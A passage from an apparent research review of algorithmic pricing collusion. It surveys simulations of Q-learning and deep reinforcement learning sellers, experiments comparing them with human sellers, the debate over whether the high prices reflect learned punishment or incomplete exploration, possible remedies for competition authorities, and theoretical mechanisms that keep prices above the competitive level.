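| A seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 permitted prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
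| Products that buyers consider identical | above 0.77 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |

More sellers reduce the index, as theory predicts, but some of the decline comes from the learning method. With three sellers a program's table has about 50,000 cells, and with four it has over 750,000, so the same amount of exploration visits each cell far less often. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

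Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion because the sellers must agree on how to divide the profit as well as on a price level. The programs still coordinated, but on terms that favored the high-cost seller. Joint profit would have been highest if the low-cost seller had taken more of the market, but the high-cost seller would have lost profit because neither program can pay the other to give up sales. Part of the drop from 0.85 to 0.71 therefore reflects how the market was divided, and is little evidence of how well the programs keep prices up.

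Random entry and exit weakened collusion more than any other change that left the sellers patient. Fewer than 10% of these markets ended with both programs playing a best response, punishments were mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases. Real markets would usually combine several of these difficulties, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each one separately.

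The result for the discount factor supports their interpretation. At a discount factor of 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39 for Friedman's strategy, the profit index fell to 0.16. Most of that could be a rounding effect, because the competitive price of 1.473 is not on the list of permitted prices and two sellers who charge the next higher permitted price have an index of about 0.12. Programs without memory also priced close to the competitive level, contrary to what Waltman and Kaymak had found. This suggests that the high prices in this market depend on the ability to react to the last round.

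The match with theory is imperfect. The index starts to fall well before the discount factor reaches the threshold, and it rises slightly again below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise to a side effect of the update formula, in which a lower discount factor gives new profits more weight relative to old estimates and so makes learning less stable. The initial table also affects the outcome. When Calvano and colleagues filled it with very high values and turned off random exploration, the programs earned almost the full monopoly profit. The programs still kept trying other prices, because each price looked worse once they had tried it. How a program learns can therefore affect the final price as much as market incentives do.

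### Sellers who move in turn

*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021, RAND Journal of Economics) studied learning programs that change their prices in turn, as the two booksellers did. Each seller has to keep its price while the other responds, and each program remembers only its rival's current price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that Klein also used a simpler demand curve, in which sales fall in a straight line as the price rises.

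Klein's Q-learning programs also reached prices above the competitive level, but the pricing pattern depended on how many prices they could choose from. With a short list, the programs could settle on a constant high price. With longer lists, they increasingly ended in cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the other followed. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole described such cycles in theory in 1988 and named them after the economist Francis Edgeworth.

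The average price over a cycle can be high, even though the cycle looks like competition for most of its length. Suppose the unit cost is zero, the monopoly price is 0.50, and the price falls through 0.50, 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.17 before it jumps back to 0.50. The average is 0.33, while competition would keep the price at or just above zero. The seller who raises the price first loses its customers until the other follows, so each prefers the other to go first.

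Calvano and colleagues have reservations about the design. They argue that software can change a price at any time, and that forcing each seller to keep its price for a while may itself help the sellers coordinate, because the rival will see any increase before the seller can withdraw it. But real programs seldom act at exactly the same moment, so both designs are simplifications. The general finding is stronger because high prices appeared in both designs and because, according to *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), average prices in both dropped after a deviation and then gradually recovered.

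### Trading programs and "artificial stupidity"

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) studies the question in financial markets. Its programs choose how much of an asset to buy or sell, so they are not pricing algorithms in the strict sense, but their orders affect the price. Each program has private information about the asset's value. If it trades heavily on that information, the price moves toward the true value and little profit is left for anyone. Informed traders would therefore earn more if they all traded cautiously, just as sellers earn more if nobody undercuts. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the programs learned to earn such profits at the expense of other market participants, without communicating or being instructed to coordinate.

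They did so in two ways. One resembles what Calvano and colleagues describe. The programs trade cautiously as long as the price stays in its usual range, and aggressively for a time if the price suggests that one of them has stopped trading cautiously. This works only when outsiders do little random trading, because the programs have to infer from the price what the others are doing.

The other way, which Dou and co-authors call "artificial stupidity," needs no threat and comes from an asymmetry in how the programs correct their mistakes. Suppose heavy trading is the most profitable choice for a single program, but its results vary a lot because of random trading by others. If an unlucky result pushes the program's estimate for heavy trading too low, it stops choosing heavy trading, gets no new results and keeps the wrong estimate. If a lucky result pushes the estimate too high, the program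 trades heavily again and soon corrects the error. Over time, the remaining errors make heavy trading look less profitable than it is. All the programs learn by the same method, so they all become too cautious, and together they earn more than if each had learned correctly.

Threats to punish deviations and the learning error both lead to high profits, so an investigator could not tell from profits alone which one produced them. The difference matters for prevention because a noisier market makes deviations harder to detect, and so threats harder to maintain, but also produces more of the unlucky results that the learning error depends on.

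### Comparisons with human sellers

People can also keep prices high without talking, so a simulation alone cannot show whether software makes tacit collusion worse. According to a survey that Calvano and colleagues cite, early laboratory experiments often found tacit collusion with two human sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. Later experiments have had less clear results. A profit index of 0.56 with four programs looks high by comparison, but the people and the programs were playing in different markets.

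*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2022) studies pricing algorithms and people in the same market environment. Two or three sellers offer an identical product with no production cost, and each chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is at most 4, and sellers tied at the lowest price split the customers equally. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Total sales are the same at every price in this range, so the price index and the profit index are equal when all sellers charge the same price.

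With two sellers at the monopoly price, each earns 120 a round. A seller that undercuts to 3 earns 180 for one round, then 30 a round under competitive pricing. With three sellers the figures are 80, 180 and 20, which makes undercutting much more attractive. Friedman's strategy can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least 0.4 with two sellers or 0.625 with three. The programs used 0.95.

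Werner trained Q-learning programs for the same range of learning and exploration settings as Calvano and colleagues, again with 1,000 markets for each combination. With two sellers, the average price was above 3 (an index above 0.67) for over 93% of the settings. With three sellers, it never exceeded 2.4 (an index of 0.47). The two-seller prices are stronger evidence of collusion than prices around 2 would be. When both sellers charge 2, each earns 60, and a seller who undercuts to 1 also earns 60, so even sellers who care only about the current round have no reason to change their price.

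The human part of the experiment ran online in 2021 with 313 participants. They played in three successive markets, which lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new partners in each. After each round the market continued with a probability of 95%, to match the programs' discount factor. Some markets had only human sellers. In others, people competed with one or two programs whose policies Werner had frozen after training. The policies came from the setting that scored best on a combination of profit and closeness to a best response. Participants knew which sellers used a program, but not its objective or how it had learned.

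Markets with two programs had higher prices than markets with two people. A program paired with a person did about as well as two people did. Among markets with three sellers, those with one program were more competitive than all-human markets, but those in which most sellers used programs could have higher prices than all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced. The evidence on three sellers is thin because participants who meet in successive markets influence each other, so Werner counts each group as one observation and has only seven each for the all-human markets and those with one program. Werner also softened the claim that markets "become more collusive" when algorithms replace people, which appeared in the abstract of the 2022 version, to "can become" in a later version (Werner 2025).

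Even a program that does not learn can affect how people price. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, let people compete with a program that followed tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that starts by cooperating and then copies what the others did in the previous round. According to Werner's summary, markets with three sellers were more collusive when one seller was this program than when all three were people. The program made no difference in markets with four sellers, and it did not matter whether participants knew that they faced a program. Normann and Sternberg explain the effect by predictability. A person who keeps the price high risks being undercut by someone who may change strategy at any time, and a fixed rule removes part of that risk. But Werner's programs were just as predictable after freezing, and one of them lowered prices in a market of three, so predictability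 cannot be enough and the content of the rule must matter as well.

Unlike Werner, Kasberger and colleagues found that people generally cooperate more than Q-learning programs. They reduced the market to a two-player prisoner's dilemma. In pricing terms, both players earn R if both keep the price high and 25 if both cut it. If only one cuts, that player earns 50 and the other earns 12. They tested rewards R of 32, 40 and 48 with discount factors of 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When both the reward and the discount factor were low, the programs never cooperated, while people sometimes did. Programs that explored more during training cooperated more, and they overtook people when the reward and the discount factor were both very high.

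With only two options, the programs' strategies are easy to identify. People mostly used tit-for-tat or a version of Friedman's strategy. The programs also used tit-for-tat, but hardly ever Friedman's. Many used a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which the most successful of Werner's programs had also learned. A player who follows it charges the high price if both players charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. If two such players are charging the high price and one of them cuts, their prices differ, so both charge the low price in the next round. Their prices then match, so both return to the high price. This is a small-scale version of the price war and recovery that Calvano and colleagues observed.

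Such a mild punishment works only when cooperation pays well. A player who cuts earns 50 and then 25, instead of R twice, so the rule deters cutting if

δ ≥ (50 − R) / (R − 25)

For R = 48 the threshold is 0.09, and for R = 40 it is 0.67. For R = 32 it is 2.57, which no discount factor can reach, although the threshold for Friedman's strategy is 0.72. The programs' preference for a forgiving rule may be one reason they fall behind people when the reward is low. This preference depends on the training, since the unforgiving strategy became common when Kasberger and colleagues trained programs in larger groups with changing partners.

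Either of two differences could explain why Werner's results are the opposite of those from the prisoner's dilemma. A player who keeps the price high alone loses 52% of the gap between competitive profit and the profit from undercutting in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 20% in Werner's market with two sellers, and the programs lag behind people most when cooperation is risky. People in Werner's market also had to find a common price among six, which is harder than choosing between two options. A stronger immediate temptation to undercut does not explain the disagreement, because holding the monopoly price secures 60% of the gap both in Werner's market and in the prisoner's dilemma at R = 40. The experiments so far do not support a general claim that learning programs collude more readily than people.

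### A million rounds of training

The most practical objection to the simulations is that the programs learn too slowly. In the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, they needed 850,000 rounds on average. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares such numbers with the German retail fuel market, where prices change about once an hour. At that pace, a million rounds would take 114 years. Even with a new price every five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take eight years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

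Calvano and colleagues reply that the programs' profits begin to rise long before the policies settle. They measure the rise against the profit that random exploration alone would produce. That profit is already well above the competitive level because most of the permitted prices are above the competitive price. The early gains over this benchmark are small, however, and a firm would have to tolerate a program that still sets many prices at random.

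Their main reply is that firms would train the software offline, in a simulated market, before using it. This takes a few seconds of computing time for the programs in these experiments. Werner adds that a firm would want to test a pricing program before using it for real sales anyway, and that modern methods of estimating demand make it realistic to build the simulation.

Offline training solves the problem of learning time, but a program trained against one rival may not cooperate with another. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained programs, the profit index at first fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The simulated market may also differ from the real one. Werner's mixed markets offer some evidence that offline training can still work, because programs that had learned entirely offline kept prices about as high with human strangers as two people did. However, that market had six prices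 and known demand, and a single program among three sellers did not keep prices as high as people alone did.

Faster learning methods are another response to the objection. Q-learning does not use the similarity between the effects of neighboring prices. Methods that estimate the whole table as a smooth function, often with a neural network, can learn about many cells from one round. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a literature review, describes a study by Hettich from the same year that used such a method in the market of Calvano and colleagues. The programs learned to collude faster, and their final profits were slightly lower. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* also reports much faster learning, with policies that are best responses to each other, but only in a subset of runs.

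That paper also explains why so much of the original training is unproductive. A rival that prices at random neither rewards high prices nor punishes low ones, so a program cannot learn to collude while its rival is mostly exploring. In the case Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, each program sets more than half of its prices at random for the first 173,000 rounds. A different exploration schedule could shorten this phase considerably.

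It is also uncertain how many firms use Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that the method is particularly important or widespread in pricing. Werner considers it a reasonable stand-in because many of the most successful learning systems build on the same ideas, and firms rarely disclose what they use. The number of rounds in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how long commercial software would need, which could be more or less time.

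## What keeps the simulated prices high

The price war that follows a forced price cut could be a learned punishment that keeps the programs from undercutting each other. But the programs may instead have settled on a high price because they stopped trying others too early, in which case the drop and recovery would be a by-product of how their tables fill up. Economists have argued about this since 2021. Customers pay the same price either way, but a remedy aimed at punishment may do nothing about programs that have stopped trying other prices.

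### The case for punishment

In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if the programs avoid price cuts because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they miss an opportunity to earn more. They test for the difference by removing memory of earlier rounds or concern for future profits, both of which punishment requires. If prices stay high without one of these, something other than punishment must be keeping them up.

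They compared the random exploration of their earlier experiment with optimistic initialization, in which very high starting values lead the program to try other prices. The program stops exploring once those values have come down to what the prices really earn.

The market was simpler than the standard one. Both sellers offered the same product at a unit cost of 1, and buyers took the cheaper offer at any price up to 2. The lowest permitted price above cost was about 1.07.

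| Program | Random exploration | Optimistic initialization |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | At most one step above 1.07 | Well above cost |
| One round of memory, future profits count for almost nothing | Competitive | High |
| One round of memory, future profits count for a lot | Over 80% of monopoly profit | High |

Programs that explored at random charged high prices only when punishment was possible. Among the patient ones, a forced price cut also set off a price war. No price war followed a forced cut where optimistic initialization had produced high prices without memory or patience. These results are good evidence that a rival's reactions affect what randomly exploring programs learn, but weaker evidence about how the learned strategies would fare against a seller who looked for their weaknesses.

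### Learning from prices not charged

An early version of this argument, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), replied to three economists who had found high prices in markets where punishment was impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, attribute such prices to how the programs learn. An ordinary Q-learning program learns only about the price it just charged, which they call asynchronous learning. A synchronous program also calculates what it would have earned at other prices.

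Suppose both sellers in the standard test market charge 1.78 and earn 0.322. An ordinary, asynchronous program updates only its estimate for 1.78. A synchronous program also calculates that 1.62 would have earned 0.354 and raises its estimate for that price. If it gives no weight to future profits, it will soon undercut its rival. The rival does the same, and the price falls toward 1.473. In simulations reported in the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, synchronous programs that ignored future profits did price competitively, while asynchronous ones could end up close to the monopoly price.

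Calvano and colleagues answer that a synchronous program needs information about demand to calculate profits at prices it has not charged, so it no longer learns from experience alone. They add that synchronous programs still colluded when they placed enough weight on future profits, even though Asker and colleagues had programmed them to assume that rivals would behave competitively. They attribute the asynchronous programs' high prices to optimistic initialization, and note that prices fell when Asker and colleagues added random exploration. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, also traces high prices to exploration, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

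Both sides therefore accept that programs can charge high prices merely because they have learned too little about the alternatives. They disagree about whether the programs learn enough from random exploration to rule this out.

### The same response to a price increase

If the price war punishes undercutting, a seller that raises its price should not trigger one. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin tested this in the market of Calvano and colleagues, in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes* (2022), and found that price increases set off the same price wars as cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the result by forcing one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the rival's price dropped, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and then recovered. The rival cut its price even though the other program's increase raises the rival's profit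 in that round from 0.32 to about 0.40.

Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, because Friedman's strategy also punishes every departure from the agreed price, including upward ones. They admit that the finding is puzzling, since the programs learn only by trial and error and gain nothing from punishing a generous rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept the logical point but add two observations from Epivent and Lambin. Human cartels are not known to behave this way, and the programs responded in the same way to a price increase toward the competitive level when the list of permitted prices was shifted below it. Because the response also occurs when there is no high price to protect, it is weak evidence that the programs follow a rule for protecting high prices.

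*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) raises a more general objection. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarize it, two strategies can reproduce the whole pattern after a forced price cut, in which the rival cuts its price, both prices return and the forced cut loses money, even if the strategies are neither best responses to each other nor a reward-punishment scheme. Only checking every possible deviation could settle the matter. The paper does this for a market with two permitted prices, where a program with one round of memory has only 16 possible policies. With 15 prices, such a program has 15^225 possible policies, a number with 265 digits.

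### Trained programs with new rivals

A seller that has learned to punish undercutting should be able to use that skill against a new rival. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues re-matched their trained programs with new rivals, leaving learning on but turning random exploration off. The profit index first fell to about 0.20, then rose as the programs adapted. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at an index somewhat below the original. With random exploration back on, the index returned to its original level.

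Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off, which shows how the trained programs behave before they adapt. They trained pairs of programs at several levels of unit cost, in a version of the market with 20 permitted prices. The profit index during training was between 0.70 and 0.87. When frozen programs met rivals from other training runs, the index fell to about zero on average and stayed there however long they played. When the new rival also had a different unit cost, it fell by 72% on average, although the market was designed so that competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every cost level. With learning on and exploration off, the index slowly returned to a fairly high level.

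Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a learning system fits the peculiarities of its training conditions. Two of their pairs had settled on exactly the same high price but reacted very differently to the same forced price cut. When the researchers combined one program from each of two such pairs, the new pair never reached the high price both had charged before.

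Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained programs that could observe only their own last price, not their rival's. These programs learned simpler patterns. Pairs of them reached high prices only at the higher cost levels, but those prices barely changed when the programs faced new rivals, a result the researchers call robust collusion. However, a program that cannot observe its rival's price cannot respond to an undercut, so punishment cannot explain these prices. They were the only high prices that transferred to new rivals, and they would therefore be spurious by the criteria of Calvano and colleagues.

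Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on the original list of 15 prices. They drew 2,000 random matchings from their 1,024 trained pairs, and the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both sellers charge the same price, 0.134 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.21, close to what Calvano and colleagues had seen immediately after re-matching. The price index was almost as low, at 0.138, for programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so disagreement about the price level cannot explain the drop.

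The trained programs also played against nine scripted rivals, and the price index averaged 0.155. It ranged only from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. These figures evidently describe the trained program's own price, because a rival fixed at the monopoly price would by itself raise the average of both prices to an index of about 0.5. An index of 0.22 is a price of about 1.57, but a seller earns the most against a constant monopoly price of 1.925 by charging 1.66. The programs were therefore neither cooperating with this rival nor taking full advantage of it.

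One of the scripted rivals used Friedman's strategy, which started at a high price and would have stayed there as long as the trained program did. But 1,577 of the 2,048 programs undercut it within four rounds, which triggered permanent punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs have no working model of their opponent. The test is somewhat unfair, because a frozen program that remembers one round cannot distinguish Friedman's strategy from any other rival charging the same price until the punishment has started. Still, it shows that most of the programs had not learned a general habit of keeping the price high when the rival does.

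### Inside the trained pairs

Once learning is off, the last round's two prices completely determine the next two, so each of the 225 possible price pairs always leads to the same next pair. Because there are only 225 pairs, prices must eventually become constant or repeat in a cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of algorithms, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that all 225 starting price pairs led to the same constant pair or the same cycle. In these markets, prices would have returned to their usual level after any disturbance.

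Calvano and colleagues had seen almost the same thing in 92% of their markets and read it as an ability to restart cooperation after an accident. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the system returns because it has no other prices to settle at. To test how much the return depends on learning, they filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and forced price changes on them too. Prices in these untrained pairs still returned exactly to the starting point in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. The trained pairs also returned faster, in about 5 rounds on average instead of 14, and to higher prices. Training makes the return more reliable, but a return alone is poor evidence that the algorithms have learned a strategy.

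They also showed that the tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule by writing two such rules by hand in tables of the same size. One punished a price cut for as long as it lasted, and the other punished it forever, using its own last price to record that a cut had happened. Both worked as intended. The learned tables had no comparable structure. On average, the programs' reactions to the rival's last price were only weakly correlated (0.18) with the most profitable one-round reactions, and for some programs the correlation was strongly negative.

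#### The cut that loses money and the plan that gains

The two studies agree on the original test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a forced one-round undercut lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92%. The seller gained 0.035 in the first round on average and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

They then looked for the best possible deviation. If one program is frozen, the other faces a fixed environment with 225 situations, and dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the plan that earns the most. Unlike the check den Boer and co-authors had in mind, this doesn't require listing every policy. The best plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own policy on average, and 93.7% more in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both programs doing so.

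A price cut can lose money in the forced test even though deviating can be very profitable. In that test, the seller cuts its price once and then returns to its old policy, which leads it through the price war. Under the best plan, the seller also chooses every later price and can exploit oddities in the rival's table. Suppose the rival usually charges 1.78 and answers a cut to 1.62 with 1.54, but its table prescribes 1.89 whenever the other seller has just charged 1.58. A seller that discovered this could charge 1.58 forever and earn about 0.39 a round, 22% more than the 0.322 it earns when both charge 1.78.

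The size of the average gain suggests that the best plans do something of this kind. If the rival always charged 1.78, a seller that had also been charging 1.78 could gain at most 10% by undercutting it. To gain 17.5% in such a pair, the seller has to lead the rival to charge more than 1.78 in at least some rounds.

The result is harder to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their pairs were best responses in the situations that arose, with an average loss of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this earlier figure measures the gain from changing a single price in those situations and then continuing as before. In game theory, if no single change raises profit in any possible situation, no plan involving several changes does either, but this guarantee fails if the check covers only the situations that normally arise. Both sets of numbers can therefore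 be right if their reading is correct, but the studies conflict if the earlier figure already allowed for longer plans.

Differences in training could explain part of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, with their prices reset at random every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but 10.4% is still far above 0.2%.

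#### Why rare situations have poor entries

As the programs explore less, they keep returning to the same few price pairs. They rarely update the rest of their tables, so those entries keep their starting values or reflect a few early visits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the result to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players have correct beliefs about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

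The programs tend to respond to any surprise with a low price, possibly because of how they start learning. In the original experiment, the starting values assume a rival that prices at random, and early experience comes from a rival that mostly does. The calculated best reply to such a rival is a price of about 1.58. If the rarely used parts of the table still reflect this, both programs will drop to roughly that price after an unexpected pair of prices, whatever caused it. The average responses to cuts and increases, 1.54 and 1.51, are close to that.

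This conjecture would also weaken two of the original arguments for punishment. Calvano and colleagues took it as evidence of punishment that prices fall further after a very small cut, because a system simply returning to its earlier prices would not do that. But a lookup table does not treat neighboring prices as similar, so a small cut can have the same effect as a large one. Calvano and colleagues also found that the rival's percentage cuts were deeper where profits were higher. This could also happen if the programs always fall to about the same low price, because those that start from a higher price have further to fall.

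Even so, such a default can discourage undercutting during training, as the rival's low prices did in the earlier Q-learning example. That would explain why patience and memory matter so much in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the rival's response does not deter the deviations a capable optimizer would choose, which the programs never discover. They don't dispute that it deters simple one-round cuts.

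#### Finer price lists

If high prices depend on well-practiced responses within a pair, they should be lower when the same amount of practice is spread over more situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by adding permitted prices between the same minimum and maximum. They kept training at two million rounds and ran 1,024 pairs for each list of prices. The table also lists the number of cells and the average number of updates each cell can receive.

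| Permitted prices | Cells in each program's table | Updates per cell | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The index falls as predicted, but the last two rows probably describe programs that have barely learned anything. The best reply to a random rival is a price of 1.58, which has a price index of 0.24. These programs ended up almost exactly there, with hardly any variation between pairs. Calvano and colleagues let their programs train until the policies were stable and found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, while the 0.24 in the table corresponds to a profit index of only about 0.37. Fine price lists therefore slow learning, but these results do not show that they prevent high prices in programs that have had enough time to learn.

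All of these results come from one learning method, with one round of memory, in small variations of one market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used a single discount factor. The argument that every path must end in a constant price or a cycle depends on the short list of prices, so it does not apply to software that can charge any price.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks. Kevin Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* uses one such method, soft actor-critic, in the standard test market. One network estimates the long-run profit from any price in any situation, and another uses these estimates to choose the price. The programs can charge any price within a range and explore more in situations where their estimates are uncertain.

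After 50,000 rounds, the average profit index across 100 markets was about 0.30, much lower than the 0.85 of Q-learning. Individual markets ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Frick calculated that two sellers who priced at random would have had an index of 0.40.

Frick then froze the policies and forced one-round price cuts. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those cases, the rival punished the cut for one round and prices then rose gradually. But after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level, the cut had been unprofitable in 41% of tests. Undercutting a competitive price is unprofitable even without punishment, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of punishment only where prices are high. Markets where the cut was unprofitable tended to have higher profits, but the correlation was weak (0.20).

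When the price cut raised profit, the gain was typically hundredths of a percent or less. This looks negligible partly because Frick averages the gain over 100 rounds. A seller that earns 5% more in one round and the usual profit in the other 99 has gained 0.05% by this measure.

Frick's map of one representative pair's responses fits the punishment reading better than anything in the Q-learning tables. The pair had two resting points. After a small deviation it returned to its high price, but after a large one it moved to a price near the competitive level and stayed there, so the response depended on what the other seller had done. Other pairs had one or two resting points. Frick also repeated the forced cuts for five rounds, and 83% of those that had been unprofitable in one round remained unprofitable. Frick did not search for the best possible plan in either test and leaves re-matching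 for future work.

The results also depend on which deep learning method the sellers use. Proximal policy optimization, another common method, reached high prices fastest in these experiments, with a profit index above 0.80 within about 5,000 rounds. At one price change an hour, 5,000 rounds take about seven months, while the 50,000 rounds of soft actor-critic take almost six years. Sellers using proximal policy optimization charged high prices whatever the rival did. They did not punish undercutting, so any undercut would have been profitable.

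### What each explanation implies for remedies

If trained programs really punish undercutting, an authority could test for this. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies obtain suspected software and test it in a simulation of the industry, which is impossible with human managers. But given the evidence from price increases and random tables, an authority that forced one price cut and saw a price war could not conclude that the software contained a rule against undercutting.

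If the high prices depend on how two particular programs have adapted to each other, an authority could try to separate the programs. A new seller, a change of software or retraining would disturb the pair, and in the tests with frozen programs such a change removed most of the price increase. But firms are unlikely to leave their software frozen, and re-matched programs that keep learning return to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this takes tens of thousands of rounds in the experiment of Calvano and colleagues. At one price change an hour, 40,000 rounds take more than four and a half years, but at one every five minutes they take less than five months. How long a single disruption helps customers would therefore depend mostly on how often the sellers change their prices.

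Asker and colleagues' results suggest changing how the programs learn. Software that estimates what it would have earned at other prices is less likely to miss a profitable price cut. This is a promising remedy for spurious high prices, but patient programs that learn this way could still collude.

The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that authorities have little reason to worry about Q-learning, because it takes too long to learn collusive strategies. The simulations also assume that competitors have committed to the same algorithm, with the same settings and permitted prices, and started it at the same moment. Den Boer and co-authors think firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronize so closely, especially since the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperforms Q-learning. They would be suspicious only of software that carries out such an agreement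 or was written with collusive intent.

The large gains from the best deviation support part of this argument, because a competitor with better software could exploit these programs. But Frick's second method needs far less time, and its high prices do not depend on a shared history with one rival. Firms may also end up with similar software without agreeing to use it. Eschenbaum and colleagues note that competitors can buy their pricing from the same supplier, and that specialists at rival firms may know each other's work well. They therefore want authorities to monitor how firms design their algorithms as well as how the algorithms behave in the market.

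## Mathematical results on high prices without threats

The dispute over punishment concerns what particular programs learned in simulated markets. Researchers have also used mathematical models to prove, more generally, that prices can stay high when no seller threatens to punish undercutting. They have proved this for several different mechanisms, and each proof assumes a simplified market and a particular kind of software. Other theorems identify conditions under which learning programs must end up at competitive prices.

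One small market will serve for the first two mechanisms. It comes from Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. Two sellers have no costs, and each of them sells

1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price

A seller's best response is to charge 0.5 + 0.25 × the rival's price. Each seller earns 0.444 at the competitive price of 0.667 and 0.5 at the monopoly price of 1.

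### A rival that reprices faster

Suppose seller A changes its price once a week, while seller B's software checks A's price every hour and charges whatever earns B the most at that moment. The software never punishes A, but A can predict how it will respond. If A raises its price by 4 cents, B will raise its own by 1 cent, so A loses fewer customers than it would if B's price stayed the same. A's most profitable price is therefore 0.714, and B responds with 0.679. Both prices are above the competitive level. A earns 0.446 and B earns 0.460, so both gain from the difference in speed, and the faster seller gains more.

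Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) build a general model on this idea in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. The algorithms in the model react to a rival's latest price but do not learn. The slower seller knows that the faster one will undercut it whatever it charges, so it has less to gain from a low price. Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Some could change prices within hours and others only once a day or once a week, and the slower ones charged more for the same products. That fits the model, but the retailers also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that speed caused the price gaps.

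The effect is modest in the small market, where the price index is 0.14 for A and 0.04 for B. The next mechanism can raise prices to the monopoly level.

### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

A seller can set prices using only its own records by fitting a straight line to its past prices and sales, then charging the price that the line predicts will earn the most profit. The line leaves out the rival's price, and the resulting error depends on how the two prices moved in the past.

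Take the extreme case mentioned earlier, in which the two sellers' prices have always moved together, and suppose both have averaged about 0.80. When both charged 0.70, each sold 0.65, and when both charged 0.90, each sold 0.55. To each seller, raising its price by 0.20 appears to reduce its sales by 0.10, but if the rival's price had stayed at 0.80, the same increase would have reduced them by 0.20. The fitted line is sales = 1 − 0.5 × price, which makes customers look half as sensitive to price as they are. The price that maximizes profit on this line is 1, the monopoly price.

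If the two prices had instead varied independently, the line would on average be 1.4 − price, and the seller would charge 0.70, which is the best response to a rival who charges 0.80.

Most histories fall between these cases. Let r be the average change in the rival's price that went along with a change of 1 in the seller's own price, so that r is 0 for independent prices and 1 for prices in lockstep. If r is the same for both sellers, the price at which their estimates keep telling them to stay is

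1 / (1.5 − 0.5 × r)

This gives 0.667 for r = 0, 0.80 for r = 0.5 and 1 for r = 1. If the prices tended to move in opposite directions, r is negative and the sellers can get stuck below the competitive price.

William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt (2015) showed that sellers who ignore each other can settle below, at or above the competitive price. According to Baek and colleagues, the proof constructs a short price history for each target price, after which sellers stay at that price. This establishes which prices are possible, but not which ones sellers would reach from an ordinary start.

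Baek and colleagues therefore start with sellers who experiment independently for a while and then always follow their estimates. Even so, r does not stay near zero and prices do not become competitive, as the table shows. Each seller has tried 100 prices with a standard deviation of 0.01, independently of the other, and for simplicity sales contain no random noise.

| Price set after the experiments | Experiments averaged 0.80 | Experiments averaged 0.60 |
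|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2nd | 0.80 | 0.69 |
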